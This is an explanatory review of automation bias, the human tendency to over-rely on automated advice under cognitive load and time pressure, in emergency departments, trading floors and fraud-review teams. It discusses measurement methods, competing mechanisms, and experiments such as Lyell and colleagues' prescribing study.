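# Automation bias under high cognitive load in emergency medicine, trading and fraud review

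## What automation bias is, and how advice reaches people in the three settings

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. The output may be a warning, a score, a diagnosis or a recommended action. It may also be the absence of an alarm, which people tend to take as a sign that all is well. The term comes from aviation research of the 1990s, and researchers have since looked for the same behaviour in hospitals, control rooms and offices. Emergency departments, trading floors and fraud-review teams are obvious places to look, because people there receive automated advice all day and often have more work than they can comfortably do.

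*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five experiments, distinguishes commission errors, in which people act on wrong automated advice, from omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

A doctor makes a commission error by prescribing a blood thinner because a machine wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. *Black Box Warning* (2023), a commentary on language models in medicine, cites research in which clinicians accepted such false readings in a quarter of cases. A fraud analyst makes the same kind of error by blocking an honest customer's card because of a high risk score, without opening the payment history. If a trader types an extra zero and does not recheck the order because no warning appears, sending it is an omission error. Researchers have difficulty identifying these errors because they can see the order but not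 why the trader did not recheck it.

Definitions of automation bias differ slightly on what goes wrong in a person's thinking. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, use the older wording, in which the automated cue is a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, emphasise people's preference for the machine's recommendation over their own judgement, even when better information is available. The older wording suggests that the person never looked at other information, while the newer one suggests that they looked and deferred anyway. Both happen, and Lyell and colleagues point to experiments in which some people opened every piece of information they needed and still followed the wrong advice. A related term,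 automation complacency, usually means watching a system too little. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), tried to explain the two together, and Romeo and Conti treat the terms as interchangeable.

Reliance means following automated advice, whether the advice is right or wrong, and over-reliance means following it when it is wrong. Reliance is often sensible, so a high rate of agreement with a machine is no evidence of bias. If a system is right 95% of the time and a person working alone is right 85% of the time, someone who always follows the system will do better than someone who never does.

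Cognitive load is the demand that current tasks place on a person's limited working memory and attention. Time pressure is having less time than the person would choose to take, because of a deadline or a growing queue. The two usually occur together, but either can occur alone. A nurse with thirty seconds for one simple patient is under time pressure but has little cognitive load, while a doctor keeping track of eight unfinished cases has a high cognitive load even without time pressure. Romeo and Conti repeat the common view, taken from earlier reviews, that both make automation bias more likely, but the reasons for expecting this are disputed.

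### What people see, and how long they have

The oldest automated advice in the emergency department is the reading that an electrocardiogram (ECG) machine prints at the top of its tracing. The tracing shows the heart's electrical activity, which a technician or nurse records through electrodes on the chest and limbs. The reading might be "normal ECG" or a warning of a heart attack. Speed matters most for one type of heart attack, the ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), which doctors recognise from a characteristic pattern on the tracing. *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG in Emergency Department Triage* (Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues, 2023) summarises American Heart Association guidance as calling for an ECG within ten minutes of arrival for patients with chest pain, and for a clinician to screen it at once. At Deutsch and colleagues' own hospital,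 which treats more than 130,000 emergency patients a year, staff take each new tracing straight to a senior emergency physician.

That physician is usually in the middle of something else. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as "Normal"* (Karim, Helseth and colleagues, 2025) describes doctors whom colleagues repeatedly interrupt to read tracings, very few of which show a blocked artery. A printed "normal" makes it tempting to sign and move on. Researchers disagree about how far to trust that label. Deutsch and colleagues found no STEMI among 2,275 patients whose tracings the machine had labelled normal or otherwise normal, and concluded that a doctor could safely read such tracings later. Karim and colleagues collected 42 patients with heart attacks from a blocked coronary artery, each with at least one tracing that the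 machine had called normal. Most of these cases came from a teaching blog, so the collection shows that such misses occur but not how often. One of the researchers also works for the company whose newer software they tested. The two groups counted different things, since many blocked arteries do not produce the STEMI pattern.

Most ECG machines apply fixed if-then rules. Newer products use neural networks, programs that learn patterns from large numbers of examples, and display more information. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system in Busan, South Korea. It shows the treating team a heart-rhythm label and any heart-attack alert within seconds of the recording, and can also grade the risk of poor heart function on four levels.

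A triage nurse gets advice earlier still, while deciding who should see a doctor first. Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, surveyed nurses in nine Shanghai emergency departments that share one AI system. The system takes the patient's vital signs from the hospital record, analyses the wording of the complaint, and recommends an urgency level from I to IV. The nurse, who unlike the software can see the patient, can accept, question or override the level, and remains responsible for it.

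A doctor using a language model types in a summary of the case and gets back several possible diagnoses, with reasons, in fluent prose. A three-word ECG reading appears beside the tracing, so the doctor can compare the two, but a paragraph of plausible argument takes longer to read and much longer to check, because the doctor has to go back to the patient, the record or a reference work.

On a trading floor, the trader enters an order on a screen, specifying what to buy or sell, how much, and at what price. Before the order leaves the firm, software checks it against preset limits, such as a maximum size or a maximum distance from the current market price. If the order breaks a limit, the trader sees a warning. The trader can override the warning and send the order if it is a soft block, but not if it is a hard block. Overriding a soft block can take a second or two.

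Traders often give a large order to an execution algorithm, a program that splits it into small pieces and sends them to the market over minutes or hours. The trader chooses the program and its settings, then watches a screen that lists open orders, positions and alerts. The time available to act varies widely, and a trader may watch an uneventful order all afternoon and then have a few seconds to stop a faulty one. An example of automation bias in this setting is failing to reread an order because no warning appeared. Clicking through a correct warning is also a serious mistake, but it is the opposite of automation bias because the trader has disregarded the system.

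In fraud review, a model scores each payment, claim or application by how closely it resembles past fraud, and anything above a threshold becomes an alert in a queue. The analyst who opens an alert typically sees the score, perhaps a few reasons for it ("new device", "unusual country"), and links to the customer's history. The analyst can then release the payment, block it, contact the customer or pass the case to a colleague. Analysts may have a few minutes for each alert, and the pressure comes more from the length of the queue than from any single case.

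Analysts never see cases below the threshold. If one of these cases is fraudulent, the model has missed it, but this is not automation bias, because no person had the chance to check it. An analyst can make an omission error only in a case they opened, for example by ignoring five unflagged payments in an account with one flagged payment.

### How researchers measure load

The usual questionnaire for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA's Ames Research Center created for aviation. After finishing a task, people rate its mental, physical and temporal demands, and their own performance, effort and frustration. Each rating runs from 0 to 100, as *The Impact of Electronic Health Records on Family Physicians* (2026) explains. In the original version, people also compare the six items in pairs to show which contributed most, and these comparisons determine how much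 each item counts toward the score. The "raw" version skips the comparisons and averages the six ratings. *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* examines this version for patient monitoring.

The index is cheap and well tested, but it has two drawbacks for this subject. Temporal demand is one of its six items, so a high total may reflect hurry, mental effort or both. People also fill it in afterwards, so it gives one figure for the whole session rather than a reading from the moment when the wrong advice appeared. Physical signs can provide that reading. *Cognitive Ergonomics*, a review of ways to lighten clinicians' mental work, lists several, including wider pupils and slower eye movements under high load.

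Experimenters often create load, sometimes by adding a second task, such as keeping a moving target centred with a joystick. A person's performance on one task then gives a rough idea of how much attention the other is taking. Experimenters may also make the main task bigger. Lyell and colleagues gave medical students prescribing cases with either six or seventeen pieces of information, and interrupted some of the shorter cases with a dose calculation. A deadline creates time pressure only if it is shorter than the time people would otherwise take.

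In real workplaces, researchers mostly measure load by counting patients or tasks. Choi and colleagues planned to use, where the records allowed, the number of patients in the department and the number "boarding" (admitted but still waiting for a ward bed). A bank could count open alerts per analyst in the same way. Such counts already exist, and using them interrupts nobody. But they describe the department as a whole, and on the same crowded night one doctor may be swamped while another waits for test results.

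### How researchers measure error

Suppose a fraud team reviews 1,000 payments using software that gives wrong advice on 50 of them. The analysts follow the wrong advice in 15 of those cases (30%) when they are calm and in 30 (60%) when they are rushed, and each time they make an error. These percentages are wrong-advice error rates, meaning the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person's final decision is also wrong.

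The rate does not show how many of the errors the advice caused. Analysts would have misjudged some of those payments without any software, and to find out how many, a researcher needs a no-aid control, a comparison group or set of cases that people decide without advice. Suppose unaided analysts misjudge 8% of payments when calm and 12% when rushed, and these mistakes fall evenly across all 1,000 payments. They would then have misjudged 4 of the 50 anyway when calm and 6 when rushed. The advice therefore accounts for 11 errors (22 percentage points) when calm and 24 errors (48 points) when rushed. Of the 15 extra errors in the rushed condition, two occur because people do worse in a hurry even without advice.

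In real studies the correction can be far larger. The students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment missed a planted prescribing error in 77.8% of cases when the software failed to flag it. They missed it in 49.1% of cases with no software, so the excess is 28.7 percentage points.

A third measure requires people to commit to a judgement before they see the advice. Calm analysts would judge 46 of the 50 payments correctly at first. If their 4 early mistakes stand because the advice agrees with them, the analysts have switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 11 of the 46, or 24%. In the rush, they have switched on 24 of 44, or 55%.

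Researchers have not settled on one of these. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies and sorts their methods into three "views". The traditional view counts a person who starts out wrong, receives wrong advice and stays wrong as over-reliant, although the advice changed nothing. The "appropriateness" view excludes that case. One formula in the paper's appendix divides the number of overturned judgements by the number of cases in which the first judgement and the advice disagreed, including those where the advice was right. In the example, this adds 76 payments to the denominator for calm conditions, and the same analysts now score 9%.

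| The same 1,000 payments, 50 with wrong advice | Calm | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 50 | 15 | 30 |
| Wrong-advice error rate | 30% | 60% |
| Excess over the no-aid control | 22 points | 48 points |
| Initially correct judgements overturned | 24% | 55% |
| Overturned judgements as a share of all first disagreements | 9% | 15% |
| Total errors with the software | 34 | 49 |
| Total errors without it | 80 | 120 |

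Comparing two studies therefore requires knowing which numerator and denominator each used. It also matters whether people see the advice before they decide. Twenty of the 22 studies had people decide before seeing the advice, whereas an ECG sheet shows the tracing and the machine's reading together. Deciding first is already a form of checking, so these experiments may well understate how much people defer to advice at work.

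The last two rows of the table assume that analysts using the software still err on 2% of the 950 payments where its advice is right, which adds 19 errors in each condition. Over-reliance doubles when analysts are rushed, but the software still prevents more errors than it causes. Rushed analysts would do better without it only if they erred on fewer than 4.9% of payments unaided. This calculation treats all errors as equal, which they seldom are. For example, missing one heart attack is worse than taking a great many unnecessary second looks at a healthy tracing.

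Skitka's first experiment found the same combination in people. Eighty students each responded to 100 events in a simplified flight simulator. Half the students had a monitoring aid, which failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students still did better over all 100 events, averaging 88.67 correct responses compared with 83.68.

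## Why a heavy load might increase reliance, and why it might not

In Skitka's simulator, students with a monitoring aid missed events that unaided students caught, presumably because they had stopped looking for them. People may stop looking for several reasons, and these lead to different predictions about how being busy affects their reliance on automation. Some of these reasons imply that busy people will follow automated advice less.

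### Competing tasks

Suppose a doctor is managing several patients while software monitors the vital signs of one of them. The doctor focuses on the others because they need decisions and the monitored patient seems to be taken care of. The doctor then checks the monitored patient's numbers less often, or glances at them without taking them in. If the software misses a deterioration, nothing else alerts the doctor to it.

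This competition for attention is central to Parasuraman and Manzey's model in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. In the studies they reviewed, complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for attention. It affected both experts and novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

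Their finding about load concerns complacency. They extend the explanation to automation bias by arguing that both depend on similar attentional processes. The prediction that a heavy load increases reliance is therefore safer for omission errors than for commission errors, in which the person has at least looked at the wrong advice on the screen.

People may keep doing some checks under a heavy load because they have practised them so often. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 25 American emergency medical services clinicians, describes an earlier experiment with paramedics in a simulated cardiac emergency. Under high stress, the paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse. If a department drills its doctors to read the tracing before the machine's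 label, they may keep doing so when the load is heavy.

### What a check costs

People may also skip a check because they think it is not worth the trouble. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) draws on the idea from behavioural economics that people weigh, often without noticing, the effort and time a strategy takes against the better results or rewards it might bring. On this view, over-reliance is not inevitable, and people should over-rely less when the right answer is easy to find, such as when judging whether a tweet is positive.

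The trade-off fits in one line. A check is worth making when

q × d × L > c

where q is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check finds the error, L is the loss if the error stands, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose fraud software advises an analyst to release a payment. The advice has a 2% chance of being wrong, a check would find the error 70% of the time, and releasing a fraudulent payment loses £1,000. The check is then worth 0.02 × 0.7 × £1,000 = £14 on average. It takes five minutes, so it is worth making only if the analyst's time costs less than £2.80 a minute. On a quiet afternoon that time costs £0.50 a minute, and the analyst should check. When there is a queue, every minute also delays other cases, some of which may be frauds in progress. If that raises the cost to £4 a minute, the analyst should accept the advice without checking.

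Following advice more under load can therefore be reasonable, which is a problem for anyone who measures automation bias by errors alone. In the example, the analyst's wrong-advice error rate rises from 30% when it is quiet to 100% when there is a queue, although the analyst made the sensible choice both times.

Still, a queue is seldom a reason to stop checking altogether. The five-minute check is worth its cost if the chance of wrong advice is above about 0.4% on a quiet afternoon or about 2.9% in the queue, so a busy analyst should keep checking the more doubtful cases. A shorter check may also be worthwhile. If a one-minute check finds 30% of errors, it is worth £6 and costs £4 even in the queue.

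Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, modelled a fuller version of this trade-off mathematically. In their model, someone runs a series of imperfect tests on each customer while others keep arriving. The person should keep testing while their estimate of the customer's type stays within a range of uncertainty, which should narrow as the queue grows. For example, an analyst might investigate any payment with a 10% to 80% chance of fraud when it is quiet, but only those between 30% and 60% when it is busy. Congestion can also make it right to classify a customer against what the test results indicate, which would look careless to someone reviewing that case alone.

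Real people do not adjust this well. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, participants responded to congestion, but not enough. They ran too few tests when the system was quiet and too many when it was busy. They were deciding whether to gather more diagnostic information, which is not quite the same as deciding whether to check a machine's advice. If the result carries over, people may already check too little on quiet days, so their checking may have less room to fall on busy ones.

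The calculation goes wrong if the analyst misjudges q. Suppose a new type of fraud has raised the chance of wrong advice to 5% and the analyst still believes it is 2%. The check is now worth £35, so skipping it is a mistake even in the queue. Load can make the misjudgement harder to notice, because people who skip checks find fewer errors and may conclude that the system makes fewer.

It also goes wrong when someone else bears the loss. If the analyst acts as though a bad release costs only £100, because the customer pays the rest, the check seems worth £1.40 and the analyst will skip it even on a quiet afternoon. Similarly, a doctor feels the pressure of a full waiting room directly, while the patient suffers most of the harm from a missed heart attack.

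The inequality omits the risk that a hurried check may lead someone to reject correct advice. It also treats effort as a drawback like any other, so it can be tested against the attention account. If people skip checks because of the effort, higher stakes or an easier check should get them to resume checking. Higher stakes should help less if competing tasks have already taken up their attention.

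### Whatever came first

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first number or judgement they see. They start there and adjust as they consider the evidence. Adjusting takes effort, so people under pressure stop sooner and their final answer stays closer to the first.

Suppose an analyst blocks any payment that seems at least 50% likely to be fraudulent. The software gives a payment a score of 80%, but the analyst would lower that to 30% after reading the account history in full. With time for only half of that adjustment, the analyst stops at 55% and blocks an honest customer's payment. If the analyst instead reads the history first and estimates 30% before seeing the score, a hurried adjustment might raise the estimate only to 40%, and the analyst would release the payment.

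Pressure should therefore increase reliance when people see the advice before forming their own judgement, and reduce it when they judge first. Reduced reliance can still lead to errors, because a hurried person who sticks to a first judgement will also resist correct advice. Hou and colleagues summarise experiments that broadly fit this pattern, in which people followed AI suggestions more when they had little time to look at the case beforehand.

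It can be hard to tell whether someone saw the advice or the evidence first. Nobody records whether a doctor reading an ECG looked first at the tracing or at the machine's label. Fraud analysts whose queue puts the highest scores at the top have seen the advice before they open the case. Anchoring also affects people who do check, whereas the effort of checking explains only why people skip checks or cut them short.

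### Why busy people may dismiss alerts

People learn to ignore alerts that are usually wrong, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. A busy person has less time to find the few useful alerts and may clear every alert unread. This is the opposite of automation bias, although it can result from the same calculation. If one alert in a hundred is right and acting on it saves £1,000, opening an alert is worth at most £10. That is more than the £2.50 cost of opening it on the quiet afternoon but less than the £20 cost in the queue.

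When a busy fraud analyst skips a check, the result depends on what the system does if nobody intervenes. If the software holds a payment until an analyst releases it, skipping the check leaves an honest customer blocked, which amounts to a commission error. If the payment goes through unless an analyst stops it, skipping the check means dismissing the alert. The same analyst could therefore appear to trust the software too much at one bank and dismiss its alerts too readily at another.

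*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for why clinicians dismiss alerts. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they have time to sort. The other is desensitisation, in which they respond less to an alert the longer they have been receiving it. The researchers used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who had received more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 drug alerts.

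Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. Those who received more than the median of 3.2 per visit accepted 15.8% of them, compared with 26.7% for the rest. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-point increase in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, which counts against desensitisation. However, Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

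The number of patients or visits per year made no difference. This is weak evidence that being busy does not matter, since a part-time clinician with few visits a year may be just as rushed on the days they work. Other results also do not clearly fit an overload explanation. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. The overall acceptance rate for drug alerts was below 1%, so it could hardly fall further.

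Many dismissals of alerts are sensible. The review *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating an override as a sign of fatigue or unsafe care, because the alert may be a duplicate or the clinician may know of an exception. In interviews reported in *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, clinicians described dismissing alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when they were already evaluating the patient for it or when the alert interrupted urgent care. Poor timing also annoyed a clinician quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, who described opening a chart for one specific purpose and having no interest in updating the patient's resuscitation status at that moment.

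### False alarms and misses

A system that raises many false alarms should lead to different mistakes than one that misses many problems. Researchers who study warnings distinguish compliance from reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as acting when an alert appears and reliance as holding back while there is none. Reliance has a narrower meaning here than usual, so "responding to alerts" and "trusting silence" are clearer terms. Logically, responding to alerts should depend on how often alerts are right, and trusting silence on how often silence is right.

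Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that people do not keep compliance and reliance so separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, one had an aid that raised 32 false alarms in 80 trials, and one had an aid that missed 32 of the 40 real failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

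Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a genuine alarm, compared with 0.37 with the miss-prone aid and 0.91 with no aid. They were apparently double-checking every alarm, yet they still agreed with 35% of the false ones. Students with the miss-prone aid kept watching the gauge and went along with only 5% of its misses, but they did worse on the joystick task. The false-alarm group also did worse on that task, even when their aid was silent and they could safely have ignored the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that they damage trust in the whole system.

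Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made an automated aid's misses and false alarms equally noticeable in a simulated drone task with 68 participants. Both kinds of error reduced trust by similar amounts, but people responded to alerts more often when the aid was prone to misses, and relied more on the absence of an alert when it was prone to false alarms.

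Neither result shows what a heavier load would do, but it would probably make people check less. With a miss-prone system, people have to keep watching even when there is no alert, which is difficult when they have other tasks. With a false-alarm-prone system, they have to examine each alert, which they are less likely to do when the queue is long. The students' vigilance towards the miss-prone aid may also be a poor guide to the workplace, because they knew the aid missed 80% of failures. People have little reason to keep looking when a system misses one problem in a thousand.

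### Advice that takes effort to read

Advice can add to a person's load. If reading and understanding it takes longer than deciding alone, a busy person may ignore it. Hou and colleagues note that emergency staff often disregard tools they find cumbersome or slow. Clinicians in the sepsis interviews complained that they had to leave the alert window before they could review the patient, which makes checking harder.

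Explanations have mixed effects. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) gave 23 clinicians ten invented cases of cancer patients with COVID-19. For the first five, software recommended admission or discharge and showed a score on a coloured bar. For the other five, it added two charts explaining the score. The charts increased effort and over-reliance for a sizeable group of participants, but the researchers also report that explanations reduced automation bias and helped with ambiguous cases. Because everyone saw the cases in the same order, practice or differences between the cases may explain some of these effects.

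A busy person might even work harder because of the advice. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, modelled a decision-maker for whom paying attention takes effort, but who effortlessly receives accurate, sometimes incomplete information from a machine. The machine always improved overall accuracy, though it could increase particular errors such as false positives. It could also lead the person to put in more effort when time pressure or multitasking had left them with the least attention to spare. Perhaps a doctor with no time to investigate a case from scratch would go by what is usual for such patients, but would look further if the machine had already answered part of the question. However, the model assumes that the machine's information is accurate, so it does not show what happens when the advice is wrong.

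### Too little to do

People may also miss errors because they have too little to do. Hou and colleagues describe research in which operators monitoring an automated system noticed failures more slowly than those doing the task themselves, because their attention drifted. The same could happen to a trader who watches one uneventful order all afternoon, and some extra work might help. Stress can also sharpen attention when people feel able to cope with it, but it tends to impair memory when they do not. Omission errors could therefore be most common when the load is very light or very heavy. If so, performance might improve in an experiment that raises the load from light to moderate, but decline in one that raises it from moderate to heavy.

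The table lists what each mechanism predicts as load rises.

| Mechanism | Commission errors | Omission errors | Dismissed alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing tasks take attention from checking | More | More | No clear prediction |
| Checks cost more time or effort | More, if the advice takes effect unless someone objects | More | More, if dismissing is the quickest response |
| Anchoring, with the advice first | More | More, if the person first sees an "all clear" | Fewer |
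| Anchoring, with the person's own judgement first | Fewer | Fewer, if the person already suspects a problem | More, if the person has already judged the case harmless |
| Most alerts are false positives | Fewer | Unclear, since false alarms can also reduce trust in silence | More |
| Advice takes effort to read | Fewer if people ignore it, more if they accept it unread | Little change | More |
| A light load lets attention drift | No clear prediction | Fewer at first, as extra work keeps people alert | No clear prediction |

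## Experiments that make the task harder or add a second task

The belief that busy people miss automation's failures comes in large part from flight simulations in the early 1990s. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people each completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

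When people had other tasks besides monitoring an automated routine, those whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures after about 20 minutes than those whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

Lyell and colleagues describe the prevailing view in human factors research as being that automation bias occurs only when people have several tasks at once. The 1993 result supports the narrower claim that several tasks may have been necessary for complacency but were not sufficient. Everyone with three tasks had the same work to do, yet some caught far more failures than others, depending on whether the routine's reliability changed. The experiment also compared three tasks with one, rather than a moderate load with a heavy one,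 and all the mistakes were omission errors.

A 2007 experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, which Lyell and colleagues summarise, made the monitoring itself harder. People watched either gauges with the danger zones marked or a display of raw numbers, which required them to remember the critical values for four kinds of reading. They did worse with the numbers. Remembering the values took up working memory, but it also made each check harder, so either could explain the result.

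The best recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs (2025), in *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance*, gave 30 people several drone-control tasks in a simulator, with an AI system helping on one of them. Each person worked at three workload levels, and the AI-supported task had either high or low priority. As workload rose, people did worse on the supported task and relied more on the AI, especially when that task had low priority. They also verified a smaller share of its alerts, even though many were false. If the false alerts had caused a "cry wolf" effect, people would have dismissed more alerts instead.

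Alami and colleagues consider some of this extra reliance a proper way to offload work. Less checking also doesn't necessarily lead to an equal rise in errors, because some of the skipped checks would have confirmed good advice.

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that extra tasks could also do harm by leading busy operators to stop tracking how well a system is performing and rely on their earlier opinion of it. This is a conjecture, because the study's participants had only one task, classifying vessels.

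### When one task is enough

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, examined whether people show automation bias only when they have several tasks. They searched 890 papers and found 40 suitable studies, six of them in health care. For each task, they rated how hard it was to check whether the automation was right.

They also found automation bias in single tasks, typically when people were making a diagnosis rather than monitoring a system, and when the output was hard to check. People can see at a glance whether a gauge's needle is in the red zone, but checking a drug alert means looking up the medicine and comparing the entry with the patient's conditions, allergies and other prescriptions. One such check may demand as much attention as several simple tasks together. Reading an ECG or investigating a fraud score is more like checking a drug alert than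 reading a gauge.

Lyell and Coiera concluded that automation bias appears to depend on the cognitive load of the decision rather than on multitasking itself. But the studies they compared differed in many other ways, and few had tested for automation bias against a no-aid control. An experiment that varied the load within one task would be better evidence.

### The prescribing experiment

Lyell and colleagues published such an experiment the same year. The 120 participants were in the last two years of medical degrees at Australian universities. Each prescribed for nine invented patients: three with correct software, three with wrong software and three with no software. Each set of three had a simple case, a simple case with an interruption and a complex case. Simple cases listed three medicines to prescribe and complex cases listed eight.

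In every case, one of the medicines was dangerous for that patient. The correct software raised an alert about it. The wrong software raised an alert about a safe medicine instead, so the student could make both kinds of error in each case. Missing the dangerous medicine was an omission error, and leaving out the safe one was a commission error. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check them in the built-in drug reference.

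| Share of students making each error | Simple cases | Simple cases, interrupted | Complex cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission errors, no software | 45.8% | 54.8% | 48.3% |
| Omission errors, wrong software | 79.2% | 79.3% | 75.0% |
| Excess omission errors | 33.3 points | 24.5 points | 26.7 points |
| Commission errors, no software | 3.3% | 6.0% | 12.5% |
| Commission errors, wrong software | 69.2% | 59.5% | 64.2% |
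| Excess commission errors | 65.8 points | 53.5 points | 51.7 points |

The paper's abstract gives 65.8%, 53.5% and 51.7% as the commission errors, but these figures are the error rates with wrong advice minus the rates without software. The error rates with wrong advice are therefore a little higher.

Wrong software greatly increased errors in all three kinds of case, and correct software greatly reduced omission errors, to 8.3% overall. Lyell and colleagues concluded that neither complexity nor interruptions affected automation bias. With wrong software, students made slightly fewer errors of both kinds in complex cases than in simple ones, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The paper's p-values imply rough 95% confidence intervals with upper limits of about a 5 percentage point increase for either kind of error, so a large effect of this step in complexity is unlikely.

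The difference in complexity may have been too small. Without software, students missed the dangerous medicine about as often in simple cases as in complex ones, and Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that this limited their ability to test complexity. Unaided students did leave out a safe medicine more often in complex cases (12.5%) than in simple ones (3.3%). Most of the fall in excess commission errors comes from that rise in the control condition, rather than from students resisting false alerts better.

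The interruption was also mild. Once per case, while a student was looking at drug information, a dose calculation appeared that required them to find and remember three facts. Afterwards they had ample time to resume, and their half-finished orders were still on the screen. The analysis excluded students who never triggered the calculation. This removed 36 of the 120 from the cases without software but only 4 from those with wrong software, so comparisons between the interrupted cases do not involve quite the same people.

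The error rates themselves are a poor estimate of those in hospitals, because the software was wrong in half of the cases in which it was switched on. Doctors would soon stop trusting a real system that failed so often.

### Load imposed and effort invested

The experiment also measured the students' cognitive load. *The effect of cognitive load and task complexity on automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2018) reported that complex cases raised load and that software lowered it in those cases. Students who missed the dangerous medicine reported lower load than those who caught it, which is the opposite of what one would expect if overload causes automation bias.

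Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) explain in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* that the 2018 paper was a second analysis of the original experiment and that theirs is a third. The three papers draw on the same group of students, so they should count as one experiment.

The result is less strange if load can mean either what a case demands of a student or how much attention the student gives it. Two students may face the same case, with eight medicines that might interact with one another and with the patient's conditions. One looks up each medicine, while the other takes the lack of an alert to mean that there is no problem. The second student does less work and will probably report a lower load.

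Self-reported load may therefore reflect effort more closely than demand. In that case, the 2018 finding does not rule out that heavy demands make people rely on software. A person might respond to a demanding case by handing part of it to the software, miss the error, and then truthfully report that the case was not very taxing. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because noticing a dangerous medicine creates work. The student has to read the entry and decide how serious the problem is and what to do about it.

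Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera favour the explanation that students put in too little effort. They call this a "cognitive miser" view, meaning that people prefer quick, adequate thinking to slow, accurate thinking. Computer logs of when students opened the drug reference give this view some support. Students were less likely to look up the dangerous medicine when the software had failed to flag it than when they had no software, and those who did not look it up missed it more often. When students opened the reference at all, they spent 34% of their time reading it if they had no software, 27% if the software was wrong and 18% if it was correct.

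Of the students who read the entry for a medicine that the software had wrongly flagged, 46% still left it out. They may have taken in little of what they read, which would also be a failure of effort, or they may have understood the entry but trusted the alert more. Reported load did not differ between students who made commission errors and those who did not, so low effort explains omission errors better. Low reported load was also linked to missed errors when students worked without software, though more weakly, so some of the low effort had nothing to do with automation.

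The logs also suggest that complexity did reduce checking. In simple cases, students spent 33.6% of their time in the reference, compared with 19.5% in complex ones. The median time was 2 minutes 45 seconds for simple cases and 5 minutes 25 seconds for complex ones. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 55 seconds of reading in a simple case and 63 seconds in a complex one, but complex cases had eight medicines instead of three, so reading time per medicine fell from about 18 seconds to 8. These estimates are approximate because they multiply a median by an average, and the averages leave out cases in which students opened no reference.

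Yet students were just as likely to look up the medicine that mattered in complex cases as in simple ones, and they made no more errors. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera find this puzzling and suggest that even the simple cases may have been demanding enough to produce automation bias, so that making them harder added nothing. The 2017 paper leans towards another explanation, that the two kinds of case were too similar for a difference to appear. Students working without software missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines in simple cases, which is compatible with both explanations. The students had no deadline and no second task, so the experiment does not cover the load of a crowded emergency department.

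Some evidence suggests that a weak manipulation doesn't fully explain the result. Lyell and colleagues describe an earlier study by Goddard and others in which general practitioners chose drugs for invented patients. Without software, the doctors were less accurate on the difficult cases, so the cases did differ in difficulty, but this difference had no effect on commission errors.

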